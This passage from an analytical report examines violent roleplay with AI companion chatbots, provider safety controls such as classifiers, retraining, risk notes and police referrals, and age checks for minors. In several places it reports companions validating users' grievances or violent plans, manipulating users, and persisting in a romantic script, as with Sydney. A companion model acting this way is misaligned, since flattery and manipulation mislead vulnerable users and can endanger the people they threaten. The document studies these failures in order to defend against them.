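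The second version has better support. Dahl and DellaVigna (2009), in *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?*, compared the size of American cinema audiences with the number of assaults on the same day. For every extra million people who watched a violent film, violent crime fell by 1.1% to 1.3% that evening, and it fell further after midnight. They attribute this mainly to violent people spending the evening in a cinema instead of somewhere more volatile, often with alcohol. The study covers same-day effects, so it does not rule out harm that builds up over years.

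### What games and pornography can tell us

Research on violent video games comes closest to testing gradual harm. Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018) combined 24 studies that had followed more than 17,000 young people for between three months and four years. Those who played violent games more became slightly more aggressive than their earlier behaviour predicted. After adjustment for other differences between players, someone one standard deviation above average in violent gaming would be about 0.08 standard deviations higher in later aggression, which is a very small difference.

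Even that estimate may be too high. Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020) analysed 28 samples and found smaller effects in the better-designed studies. In the studies that followed the largest number of good practices, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. In an experiment by Kühn and colleagues (2019), adults who played *Grand Theft Auto V* daily for two months showed no significant increase in aggression compared with those who played *The Sims 3* or no game. On this evidence, violent games probably have little or no effect on serious violence, though most of the studies measured milder behaviour such as fighting.

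The evidence on pornography is more worrying but harder to interpret. Wright, Tokunaga and Kraus (2016) combined 22 studies from seven countries and found that people who used more pornography were more likely to have been sexually aggressive. The link was stronger for verbal than for physical aggression. Ferguson and Hartley (2022) reviewed much of the same research and found only a weak association for violent pornography and none for the non-violent kind. They argued that the studies could not show whether the material made people aggressive or aggressive people sought it out. An experiment that tried to cause sexual assault would be unethical, so the dispute may last.

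### A chatbot that answers back

Companions differ from games and films in ways that could make rehearsal more likely. A user can put his own brother into a roleplay by typing the brother's name, which a film does not allow. The companion can also tell the user that his real grievance is justified, every night for months, in the voice of someone he loves. A game may award points for killing a guard, but it does not endorse the player's grievances. Companions' tendency to validate what users say is the main reason to doubt that the reassuring research on games applies to them.

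Other differences make violent roleplay less worrying. Written violence is usually less vivid than a modern game. Unlike a punching bag, a companion can also object, ask what is wrong or suggest calling a friend. And violent roleplay is often just play. In the week-long Australian study, the users with the fewest signs of distress had the most violence in their chats.

In Bushman's experiment, the students who became angrier hit a punching bag while thinking about a real person who had just insulted them. A scene in which a user stabs a character based on his real boss, with the companion cheering him on, seems similar to that exercise, while a scene in which he stabs an invented king seems more like a video game. If this analogy holds, the target of the violence and the chatbot's response to it matter more than how bloody the scene is.

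No published study appears to have tested whether violent roleplay with a companion chatbot makes people more or less violent. Related research is also scarce. McGlynn and colleagues screened more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 that dealt with chatbots and violence against women and girls. Six were about Replika, and nine used data from 2023 or earlier.

A direct study of serious attacks would be close to impossible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two equal groups at the usual 5% level, a study needs roughly this many people in each:

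$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(p_1 + p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of people in each group who commit an attack. If one person in 100,000 committed an attack in a year and violent roleplay doubled the risk, each group would need about 2.4 million people. A smaller experiment could still measure anger and mild aggression. It could assign willing adults to scenes with an invented enemy or with someone who had just annoyed them, and vary whether the chatbot approved or asked questions.

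Until someone runs such an experiment, the case for banning violent fiction between consenting adults and chatbots rests on an unproven effect. The objection to a companion approving a plan to hurt a real person doesn't depend on that effect, because a provider has no good reason to allow such approval, even if it rarely changes the user's mind.

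## Controls that work inside the conversation

A provider that wants its chatbot to take part in fiction but not in real plans can intervene at several points, from writing rules in advance to having staff read conversations afterwards. In the invented bodyguard story, most of these controls would apply to the message "My brother pays for it tonight. Are you with me?" before the man saw a reply. Much of the evidence concerns ChatGPT, a general assistant, because OpenAI has published far more figures on its controls than Replika or Character.AI have.

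| Control | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | The provider's decisions about what to allow | Instructions for the model, the classifiers and the staff |
| Classifier on the user's message | The new message, sometimes with earlier ones | A category such as "self-harm", which can trigger a block, a fixed reply or a switch to another model |
| The model's training | Examples of good and bad replies | A model more likely to reply in the preferred way |
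| Classifier on the reply | The draft reply and the conversation so far | A decision to send or block it |
| Risk tracking | Warning signs from one or more conversations | A note that affects later replies |
| Human review | Conversations that software has flagged | A dismissal, a ban or a warning to someone |

### Written rules

Rules for roleplay need to be specific enough for a tester to check. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a method for testing whether chatbots keep to an assigned role, includes a specification for a chatbot playing an undead king. The chatbot must stay in character during ordinary fictional conflict, but must calm the scene at once if the player uses the safeword "lantern", asks to stop, mentions being under 18 or shows real distress. Treating the safeword as a weakness for the king to exploit is a clear breach.

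Under the specification, the chatbot should also respond as if the fictional world were real. That rule is easy to reconcile with the safeword, but much harder to reconcile with cases where a player expresses real distress in the words of the story.

A provider can avoid some of this guesswork by restricting certain content regardless of the user's intent. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will stop reconstructing past mass attacks for any user, including how the attackers got their weapons. This will frustrate some historians and crime writers. The restriction also wouldn't help with the bodyguard, because "I'm with you" contains no dangerous information.

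### Classifiers on the user's message

In an undated blog post about safety, Replika says it labels every message, from user or chatbot, as safe, unsafe, romantic, insult or self-harm. The label helps the app choose a reply that suits the user's relationship with the chatbot. Candid.Technology reports that Character.AI blocks user messages that break its rules. Character.AI also shows details of a suicide helpline when it detects certain keywords, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*.

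Keyword filters are fast and predictable, but one would probably miss the man's message because it mentions no weapon or act of violence. A classifier that also reads the earlier turns might catch it, though it still could not reliably determine whether the brother is real.

ChatGPT can use such a guess to change which model replies. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later said that the switch is temporary and applies message by message (quoted in Willison, 2025).

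A false alarm does little harm under this system because the user still gets a reply. But Turley was responding to strong reactions from users, and a switch could be more upsetting in a companion app, where a partner might suddenly sound like someone else.

### Training the model

Replika wrote several hundred sample answers on subjects such as violence, abuse and discrimination, and trained its model on them so that it would stop condoning violent acts. In a post about this work, the company said the method worked reasonably well in short exchanges but was not a cure-all. It also acknowledged that up-votes can teach the model to agree too much, which supports the suspicion that user feedback encourages validation. The few hundred sample answers may not be enough to outweigh a much larger number of votes.

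OpenAI retrained GPT-5 with help from more than 170 clinicians, and its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three measures of the result. The table adds a column, calculated from the scores before and after retraining, that shows how far failures fell on OpenAI's own test.

| Subject | Desired replies on a difficult test | Fall in failures on that test | Estimated fall in ordinary use | Fall according to clinicians |
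|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% to 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% to 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% to 97% | 94% | 80% | 42% |

The clinicians saw smaller gains, perhaps partly because they compared the new model with GPT-4o, whereas the other columns compare it with an earlier GPT-5. But the test also used OpenAI's own definitions of a good reply, which the company had trained the model to meet, so the results probably make the model look better than it is. The clinicians' judgement is an imperfect measure too, since they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

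Retraining very likely improved the replies, but OpenAI's figures do not measure whether distressed users were better off afterwards. The three subjects also did not include threats to other people.

*OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media tested the teen version of ChatGPT and found that its safeguards did not work as OpenAI had promised.

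### Classifiers on the reply

Character.AI also screens its chatbots' replies. Protect Young Eyes quotes the company as saying that its model for under-18s has "additional and more conservative classifiers". Such a filter can stop a bad reply that nobody foresaw, if it detects the problem.

General-purpose filters often miss the harms typical of companion chatbots. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three such filters on 857 examples, of which 528 ended in an unsafe reply. All three were less accurate than simply labelling every example unsafe, which would have been right 61.6% of the time. Two never correctly identified a reply in which the companion tried to control or manipulate the user.

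The researchers then trained a filter on failures from their own simulated conversations. It classified 73.5% of examples correctly, which was a real improvement, but it did worse on real companion conversations. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe replies it caught with the share of its alarms that were right, fell from 77 to 59 out of 100.

### Tracking risk across a conversation

OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, as Gizmodo reports. By October of that year, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures.

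Liao, Li and colleagues measured how conversation length affected the safety of ten models playing companions. Simulated users pushed each model towards a particular kind of harm. On average, 9.8% of conversations with one reply were unsafe, compared with 19.7% of those with three replies, 25.1% with five and 28.1% with seven. In 44% of the unsafe seven-reply conversations, the first unsafe reply came after the third turn.

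This doesn't prove that the models became less careful, because a longer conversation also contains more chances to fail. If every reply had an independent 9.8% chance of being unsafe, the share of seven-reply conversations with at least one failure would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.098)^7 \approx 51\%$$

The observed 28% is well below that, probably because some situations were much harder than others. The result still supports checking every reply, and a test of single messages would miss most of these failures. Seven replies are also very few compared with months of roleplay.

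Checking each reply separately may not be enough when the warning signs are far apart. Chail's were spread over nearly three weeks of messages to his Replika companion. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a system that connects such signs. A separate model writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of serious danger. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

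When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, safe replies rose by 52% where the user might hurt someone else and by 39% where the danger was suicide or self-harm. When the signs were all in one long conversation, the gains were 16% for danger to others and 50% for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so a 50% increase could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

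The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. A wrong note could make ChatGPT respond too cautiously to a harmless user for as long as the note lasts. This would be a particular problem in roleplay if the model recorded a character's threat as the user's own.

### Human review

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that when software flags a possible threat, trained staff review the conversation and any relevant past behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for closer investigation. The company tells the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people.

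The hardest part is deciding when to report a user to the police. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged an account that had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the posts, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026). They banned the account but did not tell the police. In February 2026, Canadian police alleged that the 18-year-old account holder had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

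O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to a Canadian minister that staff had not identified credible and imminent planning. The company had since loosened its criteria for referring accounts, because a user may never mention the target, means or timing of an attack. It would have referred this account under the new criteria. OpenAI also discovered that the attacker had used a second account. The software had flagged the right person, but the ban did not keep her off ChatGPT or alert anyone who might have intervened.

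OpenAI's report to the FBI led to the arrest of a 25-year-old Florida man who had told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on USA Today's coverage, adds that the woman had saved many harassing and threatening messages from him. He pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation. He had told ChatGPT that he had bought guns, but his lawyer said he owned none, according to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. OpenAI was right that he was a danger to her, though nobody can know whether he would have killed her.

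OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for judging the number. Judging it would also require knowing how many referrals proved justified and how many threats the company missed. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team at OpenAI unable to keep up with the disturbing material. Replika's blog post does not mention a team that reviews individual threats.

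### Why most alarms are false

Bayes' rule applies to classifiers as it does to warning signs such as real names, so even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 carries real intent to harm someone, and that a classifier catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would produce these results:

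| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real intent | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No real intent | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| All conversations | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 flags are correct, or about 4.5%. OpenAI describes the same problem in its own systems and compares it to testing for a rare disease. Real intent may be much rarer than these invented figures assume. If it appeared in one conversation in 100,000, only about one flag in 2,100 would be correct.

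How a provider should respond to a flag depends on how much harm a false flag does. At one in 1,000, there are 21 false flags for every correct one. If the chatbot responds by asking whether the user is describing something real, 21 people answer a needless question for each person with real intent who gets a chance to stop and talk. That seems clearly worthwhile. If the provider calls the police each time, officers question 21 harmless people for each dangerous one. Some of those 21 will be mentally ill or frightened, and a police visit could badly harm them.

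The classifier would have to wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of harmless conversations, instead of 2%, for half of its flags to be right. Human review can remove some of the false flags. If reviewers sent the police 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones, about 46% of the cases sent would involve real intent, and reviewers and software together would miss about 15 of the 100 real cases. These review rates are invented too, and the calculation assumes that reviewers don't make the same mistakes as the software, although a realistic thriller could fool both.

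The chatbot can also ask a question to help tell fiction from a real plan, since a novelist can easily explain that the brother mentioned in the chat is a character. But a user planning an attack may lie, so a reassuring answer shouldn't cancel other strong warning signs.

Questions also inconvenience harmless users. If an app wrongly flagged 2% of harmless conversations, a user who had 200 of them a year would face about four needless questions, and a horror writer would probably face many more. The app could remember the answer for the rest of a story and ask again only if something important changed, such as a real address appearing.

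### Choosing a response

A chatbot should continue most dark scenes. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Character.AI users, quotes someone who roleplays situations that have triggered mental health episodes. The user considers the chatbot a safe place for this because nobody can get hurt. One person's account doesn't show that the practice works, but a chatbot that halted every distressing scene would prevent it.

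If a roleplay scene needs to change direction, the chatbot can soften it through an event in the story, such as a bodyguard character hearing a noise at the gate. This keeps the story going without embarrassing anyone. But a user who means what he says may take the interruption as part of the plot, so softening suits scenes that are merely becoming too intense.

If a user shows signs of real intent, the chatbot should step out of character and ask about it. Live action roleplayers call it "bleed" when a character's feelings spill over to the player, and they use safety protocols to limit it. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) applies the idea to a conversation in which a chatbot calling itself Sydney declared its love for the journalist Kevin Roose. Roose tried and failed to change the subject. The chatbot returned to normal only when he treated it as a tool and asked for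 help buying a rake. A lonely user may find it harder than a journalist did to leave such a scene, so the app should provide a way out.

The app can do this itself, without relying on the character. *A Generative AI Driven Interactive Narrative Serious Game for Stress Relief* (2026) describes a game that scores each round of conversation. If the score is zero, the game stops and advises the player to seek help from a hospital or mental health service. A companion app could likewise show its question outside the chat, in the provider's name, so the user doesn't mistake it for another line from the bodyguard.

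When the danger is to the user, the app can offer help through a crisis protocol, which some laws now require. For messages about self-harm, Replika replaces generated replies with ones that people have written or selected. These include expressions of concern, questions about what set off the feelings and whether the user is in a safe place, and hotline numbers. A "Get Help" button also leads to exercises for panic attacks and sleeplessness, which the company wrote with therapists.

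Fixed replies stop the model from generating a dangerous answer, but they work only if the classifier detects the problem. This may partly explain why Replika responded better to suicidal thoughts than to eating disorders in the first simulated test. Its poor results in the newer test on suicide suggest that the protocol either often failed to start or was not enough.

A chatbot should refuse to help with a plan to hurt someone, but Ni and Yang (2025) argue in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* that an abrupt refusal can make a distressed user feel ashamed or abandoned and less willing to seek help. They propose that the chatbot acknowledge the user's feelings, explain the limit in plain words, offer at least two safe options and make clear that the limit is not the user's fault.

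Their paper draws on counselling theory and some users' accounts but includes no experiment. The grief that followed Replika's 2023 filter makes the concern plausible. According to The Decoder, some users said the filter also blocked non-erotic talk about relationships. But the approach needs care when the user is threatening someone else. The chatbot can fairly tell the man threatening his brother "It makes sense that you're furious" only if it also says plainly that it won't support hurting his brother.

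Ending the chat is harsher still. Constantin reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone appears fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. Ending the chat stops the chatbot from encouraging the user further, but it could also cut off someone who has confided in nobody else. It therefore seems best reserved for users who persist after the chatbot has asked a question and offered help.

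The remaining option is to alert a person. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, May 2026) announced a feature that lets adult users choose someone the company may notify if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. ChatGPT first tells the user that it may send an alert and suggests ways to start a conversation with the contact. Trained staff then review the case, ideally within an hour. The contact learns only that self-harm came up in a worrying way.

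Because the user has chosen the contact, a false alarm is much less serious than a mistaken call to the police. But the feature doesn't cover threats to others, and OpenAI's announcement gives no results. Nobody appears to have compared these responses in a companion app.

### Controls for users

Users can sometimes set limits themselves. A safeword such as "lantern" is easy to enforce because a simple program can recognise it and stop the scene, whatever the model would have written next. However, a user may be too upset to remember it. Content settings also need to be enforced by a program outside the model.

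According to Vodafone, Replika users can edit or delete facts that the app has stored about them, but they can't delete messages without deleting their whole account. Someone who wants the chatbot to stop mentioning an ex-husband can delete the stored fact about him, but not the old messages. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companions, recommends clear ways to delete memories, start over or leave without emotional pressure. It also recommends that chatbots never act jealous or hurt when a user leaves.

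Break reminders are easier to provide. ChatGPT suggests breaks during long sessions, and Character.AI notifies users after an hour, according to Qustodio's *Is Character AI safe for kids?* Neither source gives evidence that the reminders change what people do. Reminders based on time also work the same way whether a user is roleplaying a dragon hunt or planning revenge.

Character.AI also limits which user-made characters people can reach. It told parents that teenagers could use only a narrower set of its hundreds of millions of characters, according to Protect Young Eyes. Removing characters on that scale is difficult. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* reports that the company missed some imitations of copyrighted characters when it tried to remove them. A provider could start with popular characters, since they reach the most people and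 were less safe than others on Character.AI.

### The cost to privacy

Most of these controls require software to process intimate conversations, and some require people to read them. Many users would probably mind a human reader much more, particularly if the conversation involved sex or a secret they had told nobody else. Staff may also read chats for reasons unrelated to safety. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports that people have been reading ChatGPT users' prompts, including sensitive ones, to help improve OpenAI's models.

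Authorities can also obtain stored conversations without a referral from the provider. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests. Those numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users. But a companion app may hold years of someone's sexual fantasies, and users may write less freely if they think a stranger could read them.

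Asking the user a question first can also reduce this loss of privacy. If every flag in the invented example went straight to human reviewers, they would read 1,998 harmless private conversations out of every 100,000. If the chatbot asked first, and the provider sent reviewers only the conversations that still looked dangerous after the user's answer, far fewer people would have a stranger reading their fantasies.

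## Age checks and the exclusion of minors

A provider that wants to offer explicit roleplay only to adults has to know which users are minors. Until late 2025, Character.AI and several of its competitors mostly relied on the ages users reported. Character.AI then began checking ages and stopped letting minors have open-ended chats with its characters. Such checks can keep out most minors, but they also turn away adults, and some require people to give more personal information to companies that already hold their private conversations.

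### How providers establish a user's age

The simplest form of age assurance is self-declaration, in which the user enters a date of birth and the app compares it with the minimum age. This is cheap to run and collects very little data, but it stops only the children who give their real age.

Providers can infer a user's age from behaviour, using data they already have. A program looks for patterns that distinguish minors' accounts from adults' and predicts which group each account belongs to. Character.AI's program considers the kinds of characters a person chats with, among other things, according to techyes' *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*, a copy of a report by The Verge. ChatGPT makes similar predictions, and OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that some users can correct a wrong one through an outside company, Persona. Most users never have to do anything,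 but a program could presumably mistake an adult who likes cartoon characters for a minor.

In face-based age estimation, software estimates the user's age from a selfie, and the service compares the estimate with a threshold. The estimate can be off by years, so services often set the threshold well above the legal age. Regula, a company that sells identity checks, gives the example of a threshold of 25 where the legal age is 18. Anyone who is estimated to be at least 25 passes. Everyone else, including people whose photo is too poor for the software to produce an estimate, goes on to a second check, such as an identity document.

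An identity document gives the user's actual date of birth. Google, for example, asks users to photograph the whole document, confirm their date of birth and submit the photo. It also accepts a credit card. But some adults have no suitable document, and a document reveals the user's name.

The device or app store can also check age and block downloads of adult-rated apps to a child's account. eSafety found that in 2025 Apple's age controls applied only when someone had turned on parental controls. In February 2026 Apple announced stricter checks for adult-rated apps in Australia. One check by a store could serve many apps, and the companion provider would not need to see the user's proof of age. However, the check establishes the age of the account holder, who may not be the person using a shared family tablet.

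### How accurate face estimation is

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a continuing independent test of age estimation software. Its first report, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), covered six programs. At a threshold of 25, the share of minors who wrongly passed (the false positive rate) ranged from 4.7% to 35.3% on NIST's "application" photographs and from 13% to 33% on its "border" photographs, according to Biometric Update.

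In a later update of the test, the lowest rate on application images was 1.7%, give or take one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. That is about a third of the best rate in 2024, and the margins of error don't overlap, so the improvement is probably real.

That result still comes from the best program on one kind of photograph. The best result on border images in 2024 was much worse, and the same might be true for selfies taken in a dim bedroom. NIST also breaks down errors by age, sex, race and region of birth. The differences between groups have been shrinking in newer programs, but a check can still make more errors for some groups than for others.

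Character.AI and ChatGPT both begin their age checks by inferring a user's age from behaviour, but nobody seems to have published a comparable independent test of this method.

### What the errors mean for a million users

Suppose a companion app has a million users, of whom 80,000 are minors. An age check that passes 5% of minors and blocks 10% of adults would let in 4,000 minors and turn away 92,000 adults. More than half of the 168,000 people blocked would be adults, because adults far outnumber minors on the app.

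Raising the threshold lets in fewer minors and blocks more adults. If the software's errors follow a bell curve, the chance that someone of age $a$ passes a threshold of $T$ is

$$P(\text{pass}) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{T - a}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The table uses a $\sigma$ of three years, which means an average error of about 2.4 years, close to the 2.5 years of the best program in NIST's 2024 test for child online safety. To keep the sums simple, all the minors are 16, and 110,000 of the adults are 20, 250,000 are 25 and 560,000 are 35.

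The last column adds appeals. It assumes that 70% of blocked adults submit an identity document and that 98% of those succeed.

| Threshold | Minors let in | Adults blocked | Adults still blocked after appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 20,200 | 30,200 | 9,500 |
| 21 | 3,800 | 92,200 | 29,000 |
| 25 | 100 | 230,000 | 72,200 |

A threshold of 21 gives roughly the same result as the first example. At a threshold of 25, the check blocks 95% of 20-year-olds and half of 25-year-olds, but almost no 35-year-olds. Nearly all the adults excluded by a higher threshold are therefore young.

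The figure of 100 minors is too low. Under the bell curve, about 0.1% of 16-year-olds would pass a threshold of 25, but the best program in the later NIST update let through 1.7% of minors. At that rate, about 1,400 would get in. The software probably estimates some teenagers to be much older than they are, and raising the threshold by a year or two won't stop them.

Appeals help adults greatly and let in few extra minors, provided the second check is much more accurate than the first. If a tenth of the blocked minors also appealed and 2% of those succeeded, only about 150 more would get in at a threshold of 21. A second selfie would work less well than a document, because software that misjudged someone's age from one selfie is likely to do so again. Most of the adults who remain blocked in this example never appealed, perhaps because they had no document or didn't want to show one to a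 companion app.

### What eSafety found at four companion providers

In October 2025 eSafety required Chai, Character.AI, Chub AI and Glimpse.AI, which runs Nomi, to explain how they had protected children from July to September that year. Replika was not among them. All four companies relied on app store ratings, users' declared ages or both, and eSafety concluded that none had robust age assurance. The table shows what else they reported.

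| Service | Trust and safety staff | Action against users found to be under age | Tested all its models for safety failures | Change since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 37 | Permanent ban or suspension | Yes | Age checks, and no open-ended chat for under-18s |
| Chai | 6.5 | None | Yes | No free chat in Australia |
| Nomi | None dedicated | Permanent ban or suspension | No | Promised further age assurance |
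| Chub AI | None dedicated | Permanent ban or suspension | No | Withdrew from Australia |

Nomi and Chub AI had no dedicated moderators either. Nomi had only seven employees in total and said they spent time on safety, although it was nobody's specific job. Character.AI's 37 included 16 moderators for more than 20 million monthly users, or over 1.2 million users per moderator.

These are the companies' own answers, which eSafety did not test. Some are hard to reconcile. eSafety lists Chai among three services that did not direct users to help when they mentioned self-harm, yet Chai told eSafety that it sent such messages to a separate model, which provided "resources and de-escalation".

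Chub AI said it had blocked explicit companions for Australian users since July 2025. But when those users searched for some of the blocked companions, the site showed a message suggesting a way around the restriction. The site also had no filters on its chatbots' replies, so a child who got in had little further protection.

Chai's subscription requirement probably keeps out many children, because they can't pay or a parent would notice the charge. But it doesn't establish anyone's age, and it excludes adults who can't afford it.

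In eSafety's 2026 survey, 2% of Australian children aged 10 to 17 had used a companion app meant for adults. That would be about 50,000 children, or roughly a quarter of those who had ever used a companion. Among 13- to 17-year-olds who had used a companion or an assistant, 4% said it had chatted with them about kissing or sex.

### How Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit gradually. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company cited questions from regulators about what teenagers might encounter in chats. The company also faced several lawsuits and an inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission.

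Character.AI's age check has up to three steps. Software first predicts from account data whether the user is an adult, and most adults notice nothing. Anyone it predicts to be under 18 moves to the restricted version immediately. A user who objects can submit a selfie and, if the selfie is inconclusive, a government identity document. PiunikaWeb based its description of this process on a Character.AI employee's Reddit posts.

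PiunikaWeb (2025) found that the company's age check initially ran only in the United States, while users in Brazil, Canada and New Zealand saw no change. eSafety tells Australian parents that minors lost open-ended chat on 25 November 2025, but its report on the four providers dates the change in Australia to early 2026. The exclusion was therefore probably largely unenforced there for some weeks.

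Teenagers can still make videos and streams with characters. They can also use Stories, which TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes as visual adventures in which the user chooses how the plot develops. But they can't use Stories to talk to a character about, for example, a fight with a parent. *Character.AI will offer interactive 'Stories' to kids instead of open-ended chat*, a TechCrunch report copied by aggregoctt, points out that the chatbots can send messages unprompted, while Stories don't start conversations.

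Very little is known about how Character.AI's ban affected teenagers. Some who posted on Reddit were disappointed but thought the company was right. One was angry about the ban but also happy, because "my addiction might be over finally". Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing Character.AI, called the decision a good first step, but said the company had not addressed what suddenly losing access might do to children who had become dependent on its characters. The grief of Replika's users in 2023 makes that a serious concern, though Character.AI did give about four weeks' notice, which Replika's users did not get.

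Nobody appears to have published figures on how many minors left, moved to other apps or kept chatting as supposed adults. The often-quoted figure of 2.1 million accounts registered to minors doesn't show this, because it predates the ban. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) traces it to company records that end in March 2025, eight months before the ban.

In October 2026, 40 attorneys general told the court handling Character.AI's bankruptcy that the ban was not enough. They pointed out that it applies only to users the company correctly identifies as minors, that it does not cover Stories, and that a new owner could reverse it. They want any buyer to use age checks that don't rely only on declared birth dates. The winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, has promised to maintain Character.AI's safety standards, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of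 Section 363 Sales Auction*. A court hearing on the sale is due on 7 and 8 December 2026.

### Replika's age check

Replika is for adults only, and it still checks age mainly by asking users to enter their date of birth. Users can correct a mistaken date within 24 to 48 hours. After that, they have to confirm their age before they can chat again, though the company doesn't explain how on its help page.

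This second step probably affects mainly people who first gave an age under 18. A child who signs up with an adult's birth date would apparently never reach it. According to Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, Replika does not verify age. Replika's check is therefore much weaker than Character.AI's, even though Replika offers paying users explicit roleplay and Character.AI's rules forbid pornography.

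### A full ban or a restricted version

Before the ban, Character.AI had a restricted version for teenagers, but chatting with characters was still its main attraction. OpenAI has kept chat in its restricted version, ChatGPT for Teens, which it launched on 19 August 2026. The company automatically moves accounts to this version if its software identifies them as belonging to minors (Koh, 2026, *mandate age checks on ai chatbots to protect minors*).

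The safety of a restricted version for minors depends on its filters and the underlying model, and both have often failed in tests. A ban protects every minor the provider identifies from those failures and from risks that filters handle badly, such as dependence on a character that always agrees.

A ban on minors also gives teenagers more reason to pose as adults, and those who succeed get the adult version without the protections for minors. Others may move to a service like Chub AI. A good restricted version gives teenagers less reason to do either.

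Adults whom the check mistakes for minors also lose more under a ban than under a restricted version. In the invented example, a ban would take away the companion from 92,000 adults unless they appealed, while a restricted version would remove only the adult content. Discord's *Age Assurance Update FAQ* describes a restriction of this kind, in which people who don't verify their age keep their accounts, friends and messages but can't open age-restricted material. A provider with a restricted version can therefore more easily justify a higher threshold, because each mistake does less harm to an adult.

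In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) opposes blanket bans because they cut children off from useful tools, and prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. In eSafety's survey, 85% of the children who had used a companion or an assistant said it had made them feel something good, such as happiness or reassurance, and 47% said it had made them feel something bad. Those figures are a fair argument against banning children from chatbots in general, but they are much weaker evidence about companions, because most of the children had used only assistants.

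Parental controls are also limited, since many children don't tell their parents what worries them, and some of their conversations with chatbots are about their parents.

Banning minors from open-ended chat seems the better choice for apps built around romantic or intensely personal characters, until a provider can show that its restricted version works over months of conversation. Teenagers who want interactive fiction can still have something like Stories. A restricted version makes more sense for general assistants, which children also use for homework and health advice. No study has directly compared the two approaches, so this could be wrong, especially if many excluded teenagers move to apps with weaker safeguards.

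### Privacy and access

The main privacy objection to age checks is that they connect a person's face or legal name to an account that may contain sexual fantasies or thoughts of suicide. A leak could then be far more damaging than a leak of chats under a nickname. The usual reply is that an outside company or an app store could do the check and tell the companion provider only whether the user is an adult.

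That reply is sound if the checker deletes the document and never learns what the user does in the app. But users generally have to take this on trust, and companies can be sold. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that when Character.AI went bankrupt, its users' chats were among the assets for sale, and the company at first tried to keep the identity of the bidder's backer secret.

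Inferring users' ages from their behaviour means most people don't have to show documents, but the provider has to study how they use the app. This would be more intrusive if the provider also used the analysis for advertising, so a promise not to do so matters.

Age checks can also exclude adults. Some have no identity document, some look young, and some live in places where revealing an interest in sexual roleplay would be dangerous. Offering several ways to prove age helps the first two groups, since someone without a passport may pass with a selfie or a credit card. It does little for people who can't risk any record, but a provider could let them keep using a version without explicit content, which requires no proof of age.

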